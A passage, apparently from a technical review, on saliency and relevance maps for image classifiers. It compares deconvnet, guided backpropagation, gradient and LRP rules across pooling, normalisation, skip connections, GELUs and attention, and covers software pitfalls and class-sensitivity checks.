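Kindermans and colleagues (2016) treat each rule as an assumption about the data. The basic rule assumes that the whole input is signal, while the deconvnet and gradient maps assume that the signal lies along the weights. They tested the rules on images of handwritten digits with increasing amounts of noise. The basic rule's maps were very crisp without noise, partly because the background pixels were zero, but got worse as noise was added. The gradient maps had a noisier background from the start but stayed fairly stable. Kindermans and colleagues expect less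 noise in a network's higher layers, which would make the basic rule safer there than near the pixels.

The argument matters little unless trained networks have distractors to cancel. Kindermans and colleagues tested this in 2017 on the units of VGG-16. They subtracted an estimate of the signal from each unit's inputs and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. With a good estimate, the remainder would not predict the output at all. Using the weights as the signal direction worked to some extent in the first layer but was not much better than a random direction in higher layers. Directions learned from data did much better. This supports applying the linear argument to individual units in at least one deep network.

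### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues estimate the direction of the signal from how the inputs vary with the unit's output *y*:

***a*** = cov[***x***, *y*] / var[*y*].

In the two-pixel example, the first pixel rises by one whenever the output rises by one. The second contains only the distractor, which is unrelated to the output. The estimate is therefore (1, 0), the true direction. For a unit with a rectifier, the method makes separate estimates for the images that activate the unit and those that don't, since the weights only need to cancel the distractor when the unit is active.

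PatternNet backpropagates with these learned patterns in place of the weights, to show the signal. PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by the corresponding element of the pattern, to show how much the signal contributes. In the example, both give (1, 0) for an output of 1, however strong the disturbance. Estimating the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four GPUs, using half the ImageNet training set. After that, each map takes about as much computation as a gradient map.

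Solving the linear case doesn't guarantee success in a deep network. Sixt and colleagues found that both methods largely ignore the later layers. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that they have also shown weaknesses on tests with non-linear problems. In one of Gjølbye and colleagues' own examples, the label depends on whether two hidden quantities have the same sign, and a disturbance *d* affects all three inputs:

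*x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d*, *x*₃ = *d*.

The best classifier computes (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃). For the input (2, 1, 1), the gradient is (2, 1, −1), which gives weight to *x*₃ even though *x*₃ contains only the disturbance. PatternLocal first approximates the model by a linear function near the image. It then measures how each input varies with that function's output among nearby training images. In the example, the result is proportional to (2, 1, 0). PatternLocal needs enough training data close to the image, so in practice it works with groups of pixels.

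### Displaying the values

A colour pixel has three values, which a map usually combines into one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude to rank pixels by influence. Samek and colleagues used either the largest magnitude or the Euclidean norm for gradient and deconvnet maps, but summed the three values for LRP. Suppose a pixel has relevances of 3, −2 and −2 for red, green and blue. The largest magnitude is 3 and the norm is 4.1, which both suggest a strong effect but don't show its direction. The sum is −1, which correctly shows slight evidence against the class.

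Relevances can be added because they are all parts of the same score. The sum of three derivatives only gives the rate at which the score changes when all three colour values rise together. Adding relevances can still hide the effect of colour. If red has a relevance of 3 and green −3, the pixel appears blank even though its colour mattered, so the separate channels are worth checking when colour might be the cue.

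Deconvnet, guided and PatternNet maps are meant to show a pattern, so Kindermans and colleagues print them in colour. They rescale each map *M* to

*M* / (2 · max|*M*|) + ½,

which turns zero into mid-grey and uses the full range of contrast. They show relevance as a heatmap with one value per pixel. Red commonly stands for evidence for the class and blue for evidence against it.

Scaling each map to its own maximum makes (6, −3, −2) look the same as (0.06, −0.03, −0.02). Maps of two classes should therefore share a scale, and a relevance map should come with its total and the class score. Maps from different methods should also treat signs the same way. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a difference in display for a difference between the methods.

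### What each map allows a reader to claim

| Map | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A small change to this pixel alone would change the score at this rate | This pixel produced part of the score |
| Deconvnet | The filters leading to this unit combine into this pattern, placed by the switches | This pattern decided the label |
| Guided backpropagation | These details raise or lower the score through active units with positive signals | The blank areas had no effect |
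| Basic LRP | This pixel accounts for this much of the score, compared with a pixel value of zero | Removing the pixel would lower the score by this much |
| Alpha-beta and gamma rules | This pixel receives this share under the stated rule | The network weighed evidence for and against in this ratio |
| PatternAttribution | This pixel receives this share once the estimated distractors are removed | The pattern is the true signal in a deep network |

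All these claims concern the network, but people often want to conclude that a highlighted feature is related to the class in the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that gradient maps and LRP can't support this conclusion, because both give importance to distractors. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for the normal increase. A map would highlight age, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. Similarly, a hiring model could give weight to an applicant's sex either to exploit it or to remove its influence on another feature.

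Haufe and colleagues want a feature to count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. This would exclude age in the example, but it can exclude too much if applied to one feature at a time. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that two features can together determine a target even if neither is related to it alone. This happens in Gjølbye and colleagues' example, where neither *s*₁ nor *s*₂ alone gives any information about whether their signs agree.

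The watermark experiment in *Feature salience* shows how little a map may reveal about what a network has learned. Some networks were trained on photographs with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and others on photographs with it on half of each. This difference in training accounted for at most 3% of the variation in the watermarked area's importance, for the deconvnet and for both forms of LRP. The researchers used absolute values, so they may have missed differences in sign. But the first group of networks had clearly learned to use the watermark, because their chance of ranking a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both.

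## Fitting the method to the network's architecture

Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet for a network of convolutions, rectifiers and max-pooling. Many newer image classifiers have little or no max-pooling, and some have no rectifiers. Software usually still returns a map for these networks, so anyone making one has to know whether the rule behind it still applies.

### Why the deconvnet needs max-pooling

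In the small network from the earlier sections, changing the input from (3, 1, 2) to (4, 2, 1) switches on the hidden unit *h*₃ and doubles the score. Every map changes except the deconvnet's:

| | *x* = (3, 1, 2) | *x* = (4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 1 | 2 |
| Deconvnet | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, −2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Gradient | (2, −3, −1) | (2, −2, −2) |
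| Basic LRP | (6, −3, −2) | (8, −4, −2) |

The deconvnet's filters and rectifier don't use the input. As Samek and colleagues point out, its only information about the image seems to come from the switches and the output it starts from. Starting from the new score of 2 would double the map's values without changing its pattern.

An even smaller network shows what the switches add. Three pixels pass through the filter (1, −1) and a rectifier, which gives two responses, and a pooling layer combines the two into one number. With a starting signal of 1, the deconvnet returns:

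| Pixels | Responses | Map with max-pooling | Map with average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 4, 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| 5, 5, 1 | 0, 4 | (0, 1, −1) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| 9, 1, 1 | 8, 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |

With max-pooling, the deconvnet's map follows the edge when it moves but stays the same when the edge gets stronger. Average pooling doesn't select a maximum whose position could be recorded, so the deconvnet spreads the signal evenly and loses the edge's position. Guided backpropagation would still find the edge under average pooling because it blocks the signal at the inactive response.

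### Three experiments with and without switches

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared deconvnet pictures under different kinds of pooling. Stochastic pooling picks one number from each window at random, with probability proportional to its size. From the earlier window of 1, 1, 5 and 6, it would pick the 6 46% of the time and the 5 38% of the time. They designed it to reduce overfitting, but it also let them vary the switches.

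Zeiler and Fergus ran the deconvnet from the third layer of a small network for a photograph of a horse. With max-pooling, the resulting picture contained many of the photograph's edges. With average pooling, it had no discernible structure. Stochastic pooling gave pictures similar to those from max-pooling, with small distortions that varied with the positions picked. When they instead picked positions with equal probability, regardless of the activations, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if they did so in the lower layers. The filters and the photograph had not changed, so the outline of the horse must have depended on the recorded positions. This is a single photograph judged by eye, but the effect is what we would expect from the three-pixel example.

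The digit network that Samek and colleagues used had no pooling, so its deconvnet maps did not follow the rotation of a 3 in the earlier example. Samek and colleagues explained the same images once as "3" and once as "9", and the deconvnet gave one fixed pattern for each class. They describe the deconvnet's result as an average of the features that distinguish a class. Such an average might contain a bicycle's wheels and handlebar even if both are hidden in the photograph and the network recognised the bicycle from something else, such as the rider.

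Springenberg and colleagues tested the deconvnet with and without switches on the same trained weights. Their ImageNet network reduced the size of its feature maps with strided convolutions, which move the filter two or more pixels at a time. After training, they replaced the strides with 2 × 2 max-pooling, which supplied the missing switches. Without switches, the deconvnet failed completely for the highest layers, while guided backpropagation worked equally well either way.

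Adding the pooling also changed what the network computed, since it now kept the largest of four responses instead of the one at a fixed position. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. To control for this, they compared the methods on CaffeNet, which had max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation did better there too. The deconvnet's failure without switches doesn't depend on this control, because they tested it on the network as they had trained it.

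The deconvnet's dependence on pooling matters because networks can be accurate without pooling layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Springenberg and colleagues' best network with max-pooling mislabelled 9.31% of the test images. A network of about the same size that used strided convolutions instead of pooling mislabelled 9.08%.

ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, is an intermediate case. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) describes it as having one max-pooling layer near the pixels, followed by 16 blocks of convolutions and an average over all positions. A deconvnet signal that starts from a class score passes back through all 16 blocks in the same way for every image. The image affects the signal only at the pooling layer, whose switches move it within small windows. A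 deconvnet map of ResNet50 can therefore show some fine detail of the photograph, but its overall layout does not depend on where the object is.

### What happens at newer components

Both inversion methods were defined for rectifiers, and LRP for weighted sums followed by an activation function. Other components fit these definitions to different degrees:

| Component | Deconvnet and guided backpropagation | LRP |
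|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | Defined, but the deconvnet loses positions | Treat as a weighted sum with equal weights |
| Strided convolution | Defined, but with grid patterns and no switches | Defined, with similar patterns |
| Batch normalisation | Defined, as a fixed scaling | Merge into the weights of the neighbouring layer |
| Layer normalisation | Only the ordinary derivative is available | Treat the divisor as a constant |
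| Skip connection | Defined: add the signals from both branches | Needs a rule for splitting relevance |
| Smooth activation, such as GELU | No agreed definition | Pass relevance on unchanged |
| Attention | Only the ordinary derivative is available | Needs rules for products and the softmax |

LRP can handle more of these components, but someone has to write a rule for each. In their chapter on LRP, Samek and colleagues describe this as a drawback of the method, which relies on the network's structure and needs a backward pass suited to each type of layer.

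### Strided convolution and checkerboard patterns

Filtering backwards through a strided convolution is straightforward, but each pixel receives a signal through only some of the filter's weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Smooth Deep Saliency* by applying a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, at a stride of two, to an image of 16 × 16 identical pixels. They then add up the outputs and compute the derivative of the sum.

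Each pixel falls under exactly one weight, so the derivative is −1 at the bottom right of every 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three pixels, which looks like a checkerboard. With a stride of one, all four weights would pass over each pixel away from the border, and the derivative there would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The checkerboard depends only on the filter and the stride, so it would be the same for any image.

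ResNets contain the extreme case, a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of two. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that such a filter uses only a quarter of the input positions, on a fixed grid, and that only these receive any gradient from it. The others can get a signal only through a parallel branch of the network.

Max-pooling has a similar effect, because it sends the whole signal to one position in each window and nothing to the rest. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the amount of fine, rapidly varying detail in the gradients at each layer of a ResNet50. The amount jumped at every max-pooling step, even in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling largely removed the effect. Max-pooling thus supplies the deconvnet with positions but also makes gradient maps noisier.

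The checkerboard is a nuisance to a viewer, but it is a correct derivative. The network really does react more to some pixels than to their neighbours. Removing the pattern can therefore remove true information, and Herdt and colleagues' results suggest that it does. They tried three remedies on maps computed at hidden layers:

- Changing only the backward pass, by averaging the gradient with copies of it shifted by one position. In the 2 × 2 example this gives 0.5 everywhere.
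- Changing the forward pass in the same way, so that the network itself treats all positions alike.
- Replacing each strided convolution, except the first, with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth reduction in size between them, trained to reproduce the original layer's output.

Changing the forward pass cut ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.3% to 53.3%. The trained replacement lost only 0.2 percentage points and gave smoother maps. Herdt and colleagues then tested the maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, which should make the class probability fall quickly. For maps made with DeepLIFT, both the trained replacement and a change to only the backward pass did worse than the original network. The average probability during deletion was 11.8% higher with the trained replacement and 16.2% higher with the backward-pass change. In the reverse test, which inserts the highest-ranked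 pixels into a blurred image, the two remedies did slightly better than the original, by 2.1% and 0.8%. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the original network relies on fewer pixels because of the stride.

Muzellec and colleagues instead filter out the finest detail of the gradient, choosing the cut-off separately for each network and method. They report that filtering consistently improves a score that combines the insertion and deletion tests. Part of this improvement is expected, because they choose the cut-off to maximise the same score on training images. But they also found that a filtered gradient predicts the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient, which suggests that much of the fine detail matters little for the network's response to such changes.

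LRP treats a strided convolution like any other weighted sum. In a rectifier network, LRP's basic rule equals the gradient multiplied by the input, so its maps show the gradient's checkerboard pattern.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation keeps activations in a convenient range during training. Afterwards its constants are fixed, and it turns the output *z* of a convolution into

γ(*z* − μ)/σ + β,

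where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation estimated during training, and the network has learned γ and β. For the inversion methods this is simple. The ordinary derivative multiplies the signal by γ/σ, and subtracting μ and adding β have no effect on the way down.

LRP has to account for the constants, because they change the output it divides up. Samek and colleagues recommend merging the normalisation into the convolution after training. The weights become γ*w*/σ and the bias becomes γ(*b* − μ)/σ + β. The merged network computes the same outputs, and LRP then only has to be applied to weighted sums, rectifiers and pooling.

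Otsuki and colleagues instead pass relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, and the difference can be large. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a convolution's output of 4, and the normalisation subtracts 2 and leaves the scale alone. The result is 2, and let its relevance also be 2. Under the basic rule:

| | First input | Second input | Bias | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
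| Merged into the weights | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Passed through unchanged | 1.5 | 0.5 | none | 2 |

Passing relevance through the normalisation unchanged conserves the total at the inputs, but only by hiding the subtraction's contribution. It can also make rules that favour positive weights credit the wrong inputs. If γ is negative, an input with a positive convolution weight lowers the normalised output, yet the *z*⁺ rule that Otsuki and colleagues use would credit it. Merging the normalisation into the convolution first avoids this mistake because it reverses the sign of the weight.

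Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, can't be merged. It subtracts the mean of the current activations and divides by their standard deviation, so its scale differs from image to image. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged. The products of the inputs and their derivatives therefore add up to nearly zero, so almost none of the relevance would reach the layer below. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of over 99% with typical settings.

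In 2022, Ali and others proposed fixing this by treating the divisor as a constant. The division is then a fixed scaling, and relevance passes through it unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition, with a reference point of zero. This derivation adds little support for the rule, given Sixt and Landgraf's objection that suitable reference points can justify almost any rule. The better argument is that maps made with the rule do well in tests.

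### Skip connections

A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. In most of ResNet50's blocks, the skip connection leaves the input unchanged. Where the grid shrinks, a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of two on the skip connection adjusts the input's size.

Gradients and both inversion methods need no new rule for branches. They send the full signal down each branch and add the two results where the branches meet. LRP has to split the relevance between the branches, because sending all of it down both would double the total.

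Take a unit that receives 3 from the skip connection and −1 from the block, for a sum of 2, and let its relevance be 2. Three ways of splitting it are:

| Rule | Skip connection | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −1 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All three conserve the total, so conservation is no reason to prefer one over another. Otsuki and colleagues tried the last two and chose the split by absolute size. This split gives the block positive relevance even when the block lowered the sum, the same error as in Bach and colleagues' counterexample, where every share came out positive. That may be acceptable for someone who only wants to find the regions the network used. The basic rule is preferable here for learning what counted against the class, with a stabiliser in case the two branches nearly cancel.

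Otsuki and colleagues report that their maps beat earlier methods in a combined insertion and deletion test on bird photographs and ImageNet. They also found that the original LRP and guided backpropagation often gave noisy maps for ResNet50 or missed the relevant regions. However, their own raw maps tended to concentrate too much relevance on irrelevant regions, which they reduced by rounding the values to eight levels. Their propagation conserves relevance, but after rounding, the displayed map no longer adds up to the same total.

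The strided 1 × 1 convolutions can also cause grid artefacts. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports artefacts in ResNet maps where the contributions from the two branches differ in magnitude. The relevance from the skip connection has to be spread over a grid with twice as many positions in each direction, and if it is much larger than the relevance from the block, the grid is visible in the sum. A regular grid in an LRP map of a ResNet is therefore more likely to come from the architecture than from the photograph. The paper proposes normalising both branches before adding them.

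### Smooth activations

Many recent networks, including most vision transformers and the convolutional ConvNeXt, use the GELU instead of the rectifier. The GELU multiplies its input *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. Its output is close to *x* for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between, the output dips slightly below zero. For example, an input of −1 gives −0.16.

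Replacing rectifiers with GELUs removes the reasons for both inversion rules. The deconvnet rectifies its signal because activations in a rectifier network are never negative, but GELU outputs can be. Guided backpropagation blocks signals at inactive units, but a GELU unit is never completely inactive.

One could still combine the GELU's derivative with a ban on negative signals, but the order of the two steps would matter. At an input of −1 the derivative is −0.083, which reverses the sign of the signal:

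| Signal from above | Ordinary gradient | Block negative signals first | Block negative signals last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

With a rectifier, both orders give the same result, so the original definition of guided backpropagation does not determine which order is right. Anyone presenting a guided map of a GELU network needs to state which rule they used, and even then the map lacks the usual interpretation.

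LRP needs less adjustment. It passes relevance through the activation function unchanged, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* calls the identity rule. For the basic rule, this means replacing the derivative with the ratio of output to input. The GELU's ratio is Φ(*x*), which lies between 0 and 1, so it can't produce the huge values that the sigmoid did.

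Rules that favour positive evidence need more care. Samek and colleagues explain that the theory behind the gamma rule assumes a layer receives positive inputs, such as rectified activations. A GELU can output −0.16, which a weight of 2 turns into a contribution of −0.32. The gamma rule as given earlier would amplify this negative contribution because the weight is positive. After a GELU, a rule meant to favour positive evidence should therefore use the sign of the contribution instead of the sign of the weight.

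### Attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers. An attention layer passes information between the patches. For each patch, it computes a weight for every patch in the image, using a softmax so that the weights add up to one. It also computes numbers called values from the patches, and its output for each patch is the weighted average of these values.

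An attention layer multiplies activations by other activations. Unlike trained weights, attention weights depend on the image, so a deconvnet has no fixed filter to transpose. An inversion method can only use the ordinary derivative.

For LRP, suppose a patch gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two values, 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, and let its relevance be 2. Multiplying derivatives by inputs counts each product twice, once for the weight and once for the value:

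| Rule | Attention weights | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative × input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 4 |
| Ali and others | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Achtibat and colleagues | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2 |

Ali and others treat the attention weights as constants and give all the relevance to the values. The map then shows which patches supplied the information but not why the network attended to them. Achtibat and colleagues give half the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then propagate the weights' half back through the softmax using a rule specific to that function.

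Splitting relevance equally between multiplied numbers is a convention, and the result can depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation. If the network multiplies three numbers in one step, each gets a third of the relevance. If it multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, the third number gets half and the others get a quarter each, although the function is the same.

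Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They removed parts of the image in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least, and measured the gap between the two curves of the network's output. A larger gap is better:

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Ali and others, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
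| Ali and others, gamma rule | 6.06 |
| Achtibat and colleagues, gamma rule | 6.19 |

For image classifiers, the gamma rule in the ordinary layers made most of the difference and the treatment of attention made very little, so someone mapping an image classifier's decisions should choose the rule for the weighted sums first. The treatment of attention mattered more for language models. When LLaMa 2 predicted words from Wikipedia, the gap rose from 7.85 with Ali and others' method to 10.93.

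These rules still don't cover everything. A transformer has no built-in sense of where each patch is, so it receives this information as a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* argues that LRP methods for transformers overlook this encoding and therefore violate conservation. The map then shows only the relevance of a patch's content, not of its position. Older maps can leave out more. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the fully connected blocks between them. "LRP" can therefore refer to quite different procedures in different papers on transformers.

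### Software that returns a gradient without saying so

Most software implements the deconvnet by running ordinary backpropagation with a different rule at the rectifiers, rather than by building a separate network. If the software fails to find the rectifiers, it produces an ordinary gradient map mislabelled as a deconvnet result.

Captum searches only for modules, PyTorch's building blocks, of the type `torch.nn.ReLU`. It therefore misses rectifiers written as plain functions, and the documentation page for Captum's *Deconvolution* includes a warning about this. It also misses GELUs, so for a network that has only GELUs, Captum's deconvnet and guided backpropagation both return the ordinary gradient. Captum prints a message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations, but it does so before the search, so the message appears even if the network has no ReLU modules.

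In MONAI, a library for medical images, guided backpropagation identifies rectifiers by name instead of type, replacing the modules whose name contains "relu". A rectifier stored under another name, or as a numbered item in a list of layers, keeps its ordinary derivative.

Networks often use one rectifier module at several points in the forward pass. If a program stores only one set of activations per module, each use overwrites the last, and the backward pass would then determine which units were active from the wrong layer's activations. A separate rectifier module at each point avoids this without changing what the network computes, because a rectifier has no weights.

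Two checks catch most of these faults. The first is to subtract the ordinary gradient from the guided map. If the difference is zero everywhere, the software has almost certainly changed nothing. A nonzero difference shows only that the software changed at least one rectifier, so it also helps to compare the number of rectifiers in the forward pass with the number of modules changed. The second is to build this section's small network in the software and check whether, at the input (3, 1, 2), it returns (2, −1, −1) for the deconvnet and (2, −2, 0) for guided backpropagation.

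The backward pass can also start from the wrong value. The example code in Captum's documentation uses a classifier that returns probabilities. Anyone who copies it for a network that ends in a softmax will explain the probability instead of the class score. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the signal reaching the scores would be 0.22 for "dog", −0.16 for "ball" and −0.06 for "cat", rather than 1, 0 and 0. Removing the softmax before computing the map fixes this.

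LRP software has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it needs a rule for every operation, including the additions at skip connections, which programmers rarely write as modules. If the software merges batch normalisation into the weights, the class scores should not change except for rounding, which is easy to check. For transformers, LXT implements Achtibat and colleagues' rules.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a way to avoid the search for modules. Its program, DynamicLRP, works on the graph of operations that the software records during the forward pass for computing derivatives. It goes backward through this graph from the output and processes each operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. A rectifier appears in the graph whether the programmer wrote it as a module or a function, and each use of a shared module appears separately. The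 program still needs a suitable rule for each kind of operation, and the choice of rule affects the map as much as before.

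## Checking that the map changes with the class

If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, a map that explains "dog" should differ from one that explains "cat". To check this, we can run the backward pass twice on the same image, once from each class score, and measure how much the two maps differ. The check doesn't require knowing what a correct map would look like.

The test should use two classes that depend on different parts of the image. Two breeds of dog share most of their evidence, so similar maps for them may be right. The comparison should also ignore differences in overall strength, as the cosine similarity used earlier does. The cosine similarity is −1 if the maps are opposites.

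A patch of two pixels is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose the patch is (2, 1) and there are eight filters. Four are straight, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and four are diagonal, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). After the rectifier, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2 and 1, the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 3 and 1, and the other four give zero. The score of class A is the sum of the straight filters' responses minus half the sum of the diagonal ones, which is 3 − 2 = 1. The score of class B is the sum of the diagonal responses minus the sum of the straight ones, which is 4 − 3 = 1.

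| Method | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | −0.71 |
| Basic LRP | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | −0.45 |
| Deconvnet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | undefined |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.71 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.99 |

As in the small network, guided backpropagation adds only filters that point roughly towards the input, so both guided maps resemble the patch, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.89. The deconvnet also adds filters that didn't respond, and here they exactly cancel the ones that did.

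### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Nie and colleagues show that with many random filters, the guided map becomes a copy of the image, whichever class it is meant to explain. Their network has an input layer, one convolutional layer with rectifiers, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. For one class, the score is

*f* = Σⱼ Σᵢ *v*ᵢⱼ · ReLU(***w***ᵢ · ***y***ⱼ),

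where ***y***ⱼ is a patch of the image, ***w***ᵢ is a filter, and *v*ᵢⱼ is the weight the class gives to that filter's response at that patch. All the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *c*. At each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded, each multiplied by *v*ᵢⱼ if that is positive and by zero otherwise. The argument then has four steps:

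1. Replace the average over the filters with its expected value. This is an approximation that improves with the number of filters.
2. Split the expected value into a product of two averages, one over the class weights and one over the filters. This is exact, because the two are independent. The average of the positive part of *v*ᵢⱼ is *c*/√(2π), or about 0.4*c*, for every class, so the class no longer affects the result.
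3. Average the filters, counting those that didn't respond as zero. Each filter has a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. A filter responds if the part along the patch is positive, whatever the other part is. The parts at right angles therefore cancel, which leaves *c*/√(2π) · ***y***ⱼ/‖***y***ⱼ‖, a vector that points along the patch. This step is also exact.
4. Put the patches back in place and add them where they overlap. Away from the borders, the sum is proportional to the image if all patches have the same length ‖***y***ⱼ‖. This is another approximation, since patches of a real photograph differ in length. Dividing by the length strengthens faint patches, so the recovered image should have more even contrast than the original.

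The gradient fails at the second step because it uses class weights of both signs, which average to zero and leave only random noise. The deconvnet fails at the third step because it uses all the filters, which average to zero as in the example.

Zheng and colleagues show that the weights need not follow a normal distribution, as long as every direction is equally likely. Their version of the theorem also covers LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. They tested the condition on VGG-16 with random weights. Weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which favours no direction, gave maps about as close to the input as normally distributed weights did. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 favour the diagonals, and their maps were much further from the input.

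### Small filters and max-pooling

The number of filters needed for a good average grows with the size of the filter. Nie and colleagues estimate it at roughly *p*/ε², where *p* is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the permitted error. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. A fully connected unit that takes a whole photograph of 224 × 224 pixels as input has 150,528 weights, and the formula gives about 15 million units for the same error.

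Their experiments support this. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with a smaller photograph and 70,000 hidden units, guided backpropagation did not reproduce the image as well in the fully connected network as in a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

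When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random convolutional network, the deconvnet also produced a recognisable cat. A filter that doesn't respond at one position often responds at another in the same pooling window, and the switch sends the signal there. The deconvnet's signal therefore lands mostly on active units, the only ones guided backpropagation uses.

This match is only approximate. The switch can skip an active unit because a neighbour in the same window is stronger, and it still selects a unit when none in the window is active. Adding filters does not remove these errors, although it does for guided backpropagation. They may cause the odd texture in deconvnet maps.

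### From random weights to trained networks

In a deeper network, the signal from the layers above replaces the class weights *v*ᵢⱼ. Nie and colleagues argue that this signal also behaves like independent random numbers with mean zero, so the same result follows. To show this, they ignore the effect of any single weight on whether a unit is active, which is reasonable only for wide layers.

Zheng and colleagues object that the signal isn't independent of the activations, because the guided rule in the upper layers has already made the two similar. They prove that this similarity helps recover the image if the units' weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The trained VGG-16 meets these conditions less well than one with random weights, and its maps look less like the photograph.

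Nie and colleagues add two arguments about trained networks. The first is that trained filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer detect edges, so patches without edges produce little response and drop out of the map. The map therefore recovers only part of the image, and the filters determine what is missing.

The second argument is meant to explain why the class still doesn't affect the map. Nie and colleagues plotted the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found nearly identical histograms. They infer that all units in this layer send back almost the same picture, so any combination of them does too. This is the weakest step in the theory, because a histogram shows how many weights have each value but not which inputs they belong to. For example, units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but send back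 opposite pictures. The claim about trained networks therefore depends on experiments.

### Nie and colleagues' tests on VGG-16

For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, both in the trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In the trained network, the deconvnet's maps differed slightly more between classes than those from guided backpropagation.

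The random network shows a limit of the check. Its gradient maps are noise, but they pass because the noise differs between classes. A small distance between the maps for different classes is good evidence that they don't explain the choice of class, but a large distance doesn't show that they are informative.

Nie and colleagues also imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. They then made maps for each version's top class. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the deconvnet and guided maps stayed almost the same. We would expect this of methods that recover the image, because the image had hardly changed. It is less clear what the test shows about the gradient, because gradient maps are noisy and Nie and colleagues did not report how much a random change of the same size would have altered this one.

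In a further experiment on the guided map, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left those of later layers random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Loading weights beyond the start of the fifth and last convolutional block made almost no difference, so the fully connected layers had hardly any visible effect.

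They also did the reverse, loading all the trained weights except those of one layer:

| Layer left random | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| Start of the third block | Sharp, with much of the background |
| Start of the fifth block | Sharp, without the background |

Guided maps look much like the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The main difference is that the guided maps leave out some of the background. Results for ResNet-50 were similar, apart from a grid-like texture that Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute to the skip connections.

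### How little the chosen unit matters

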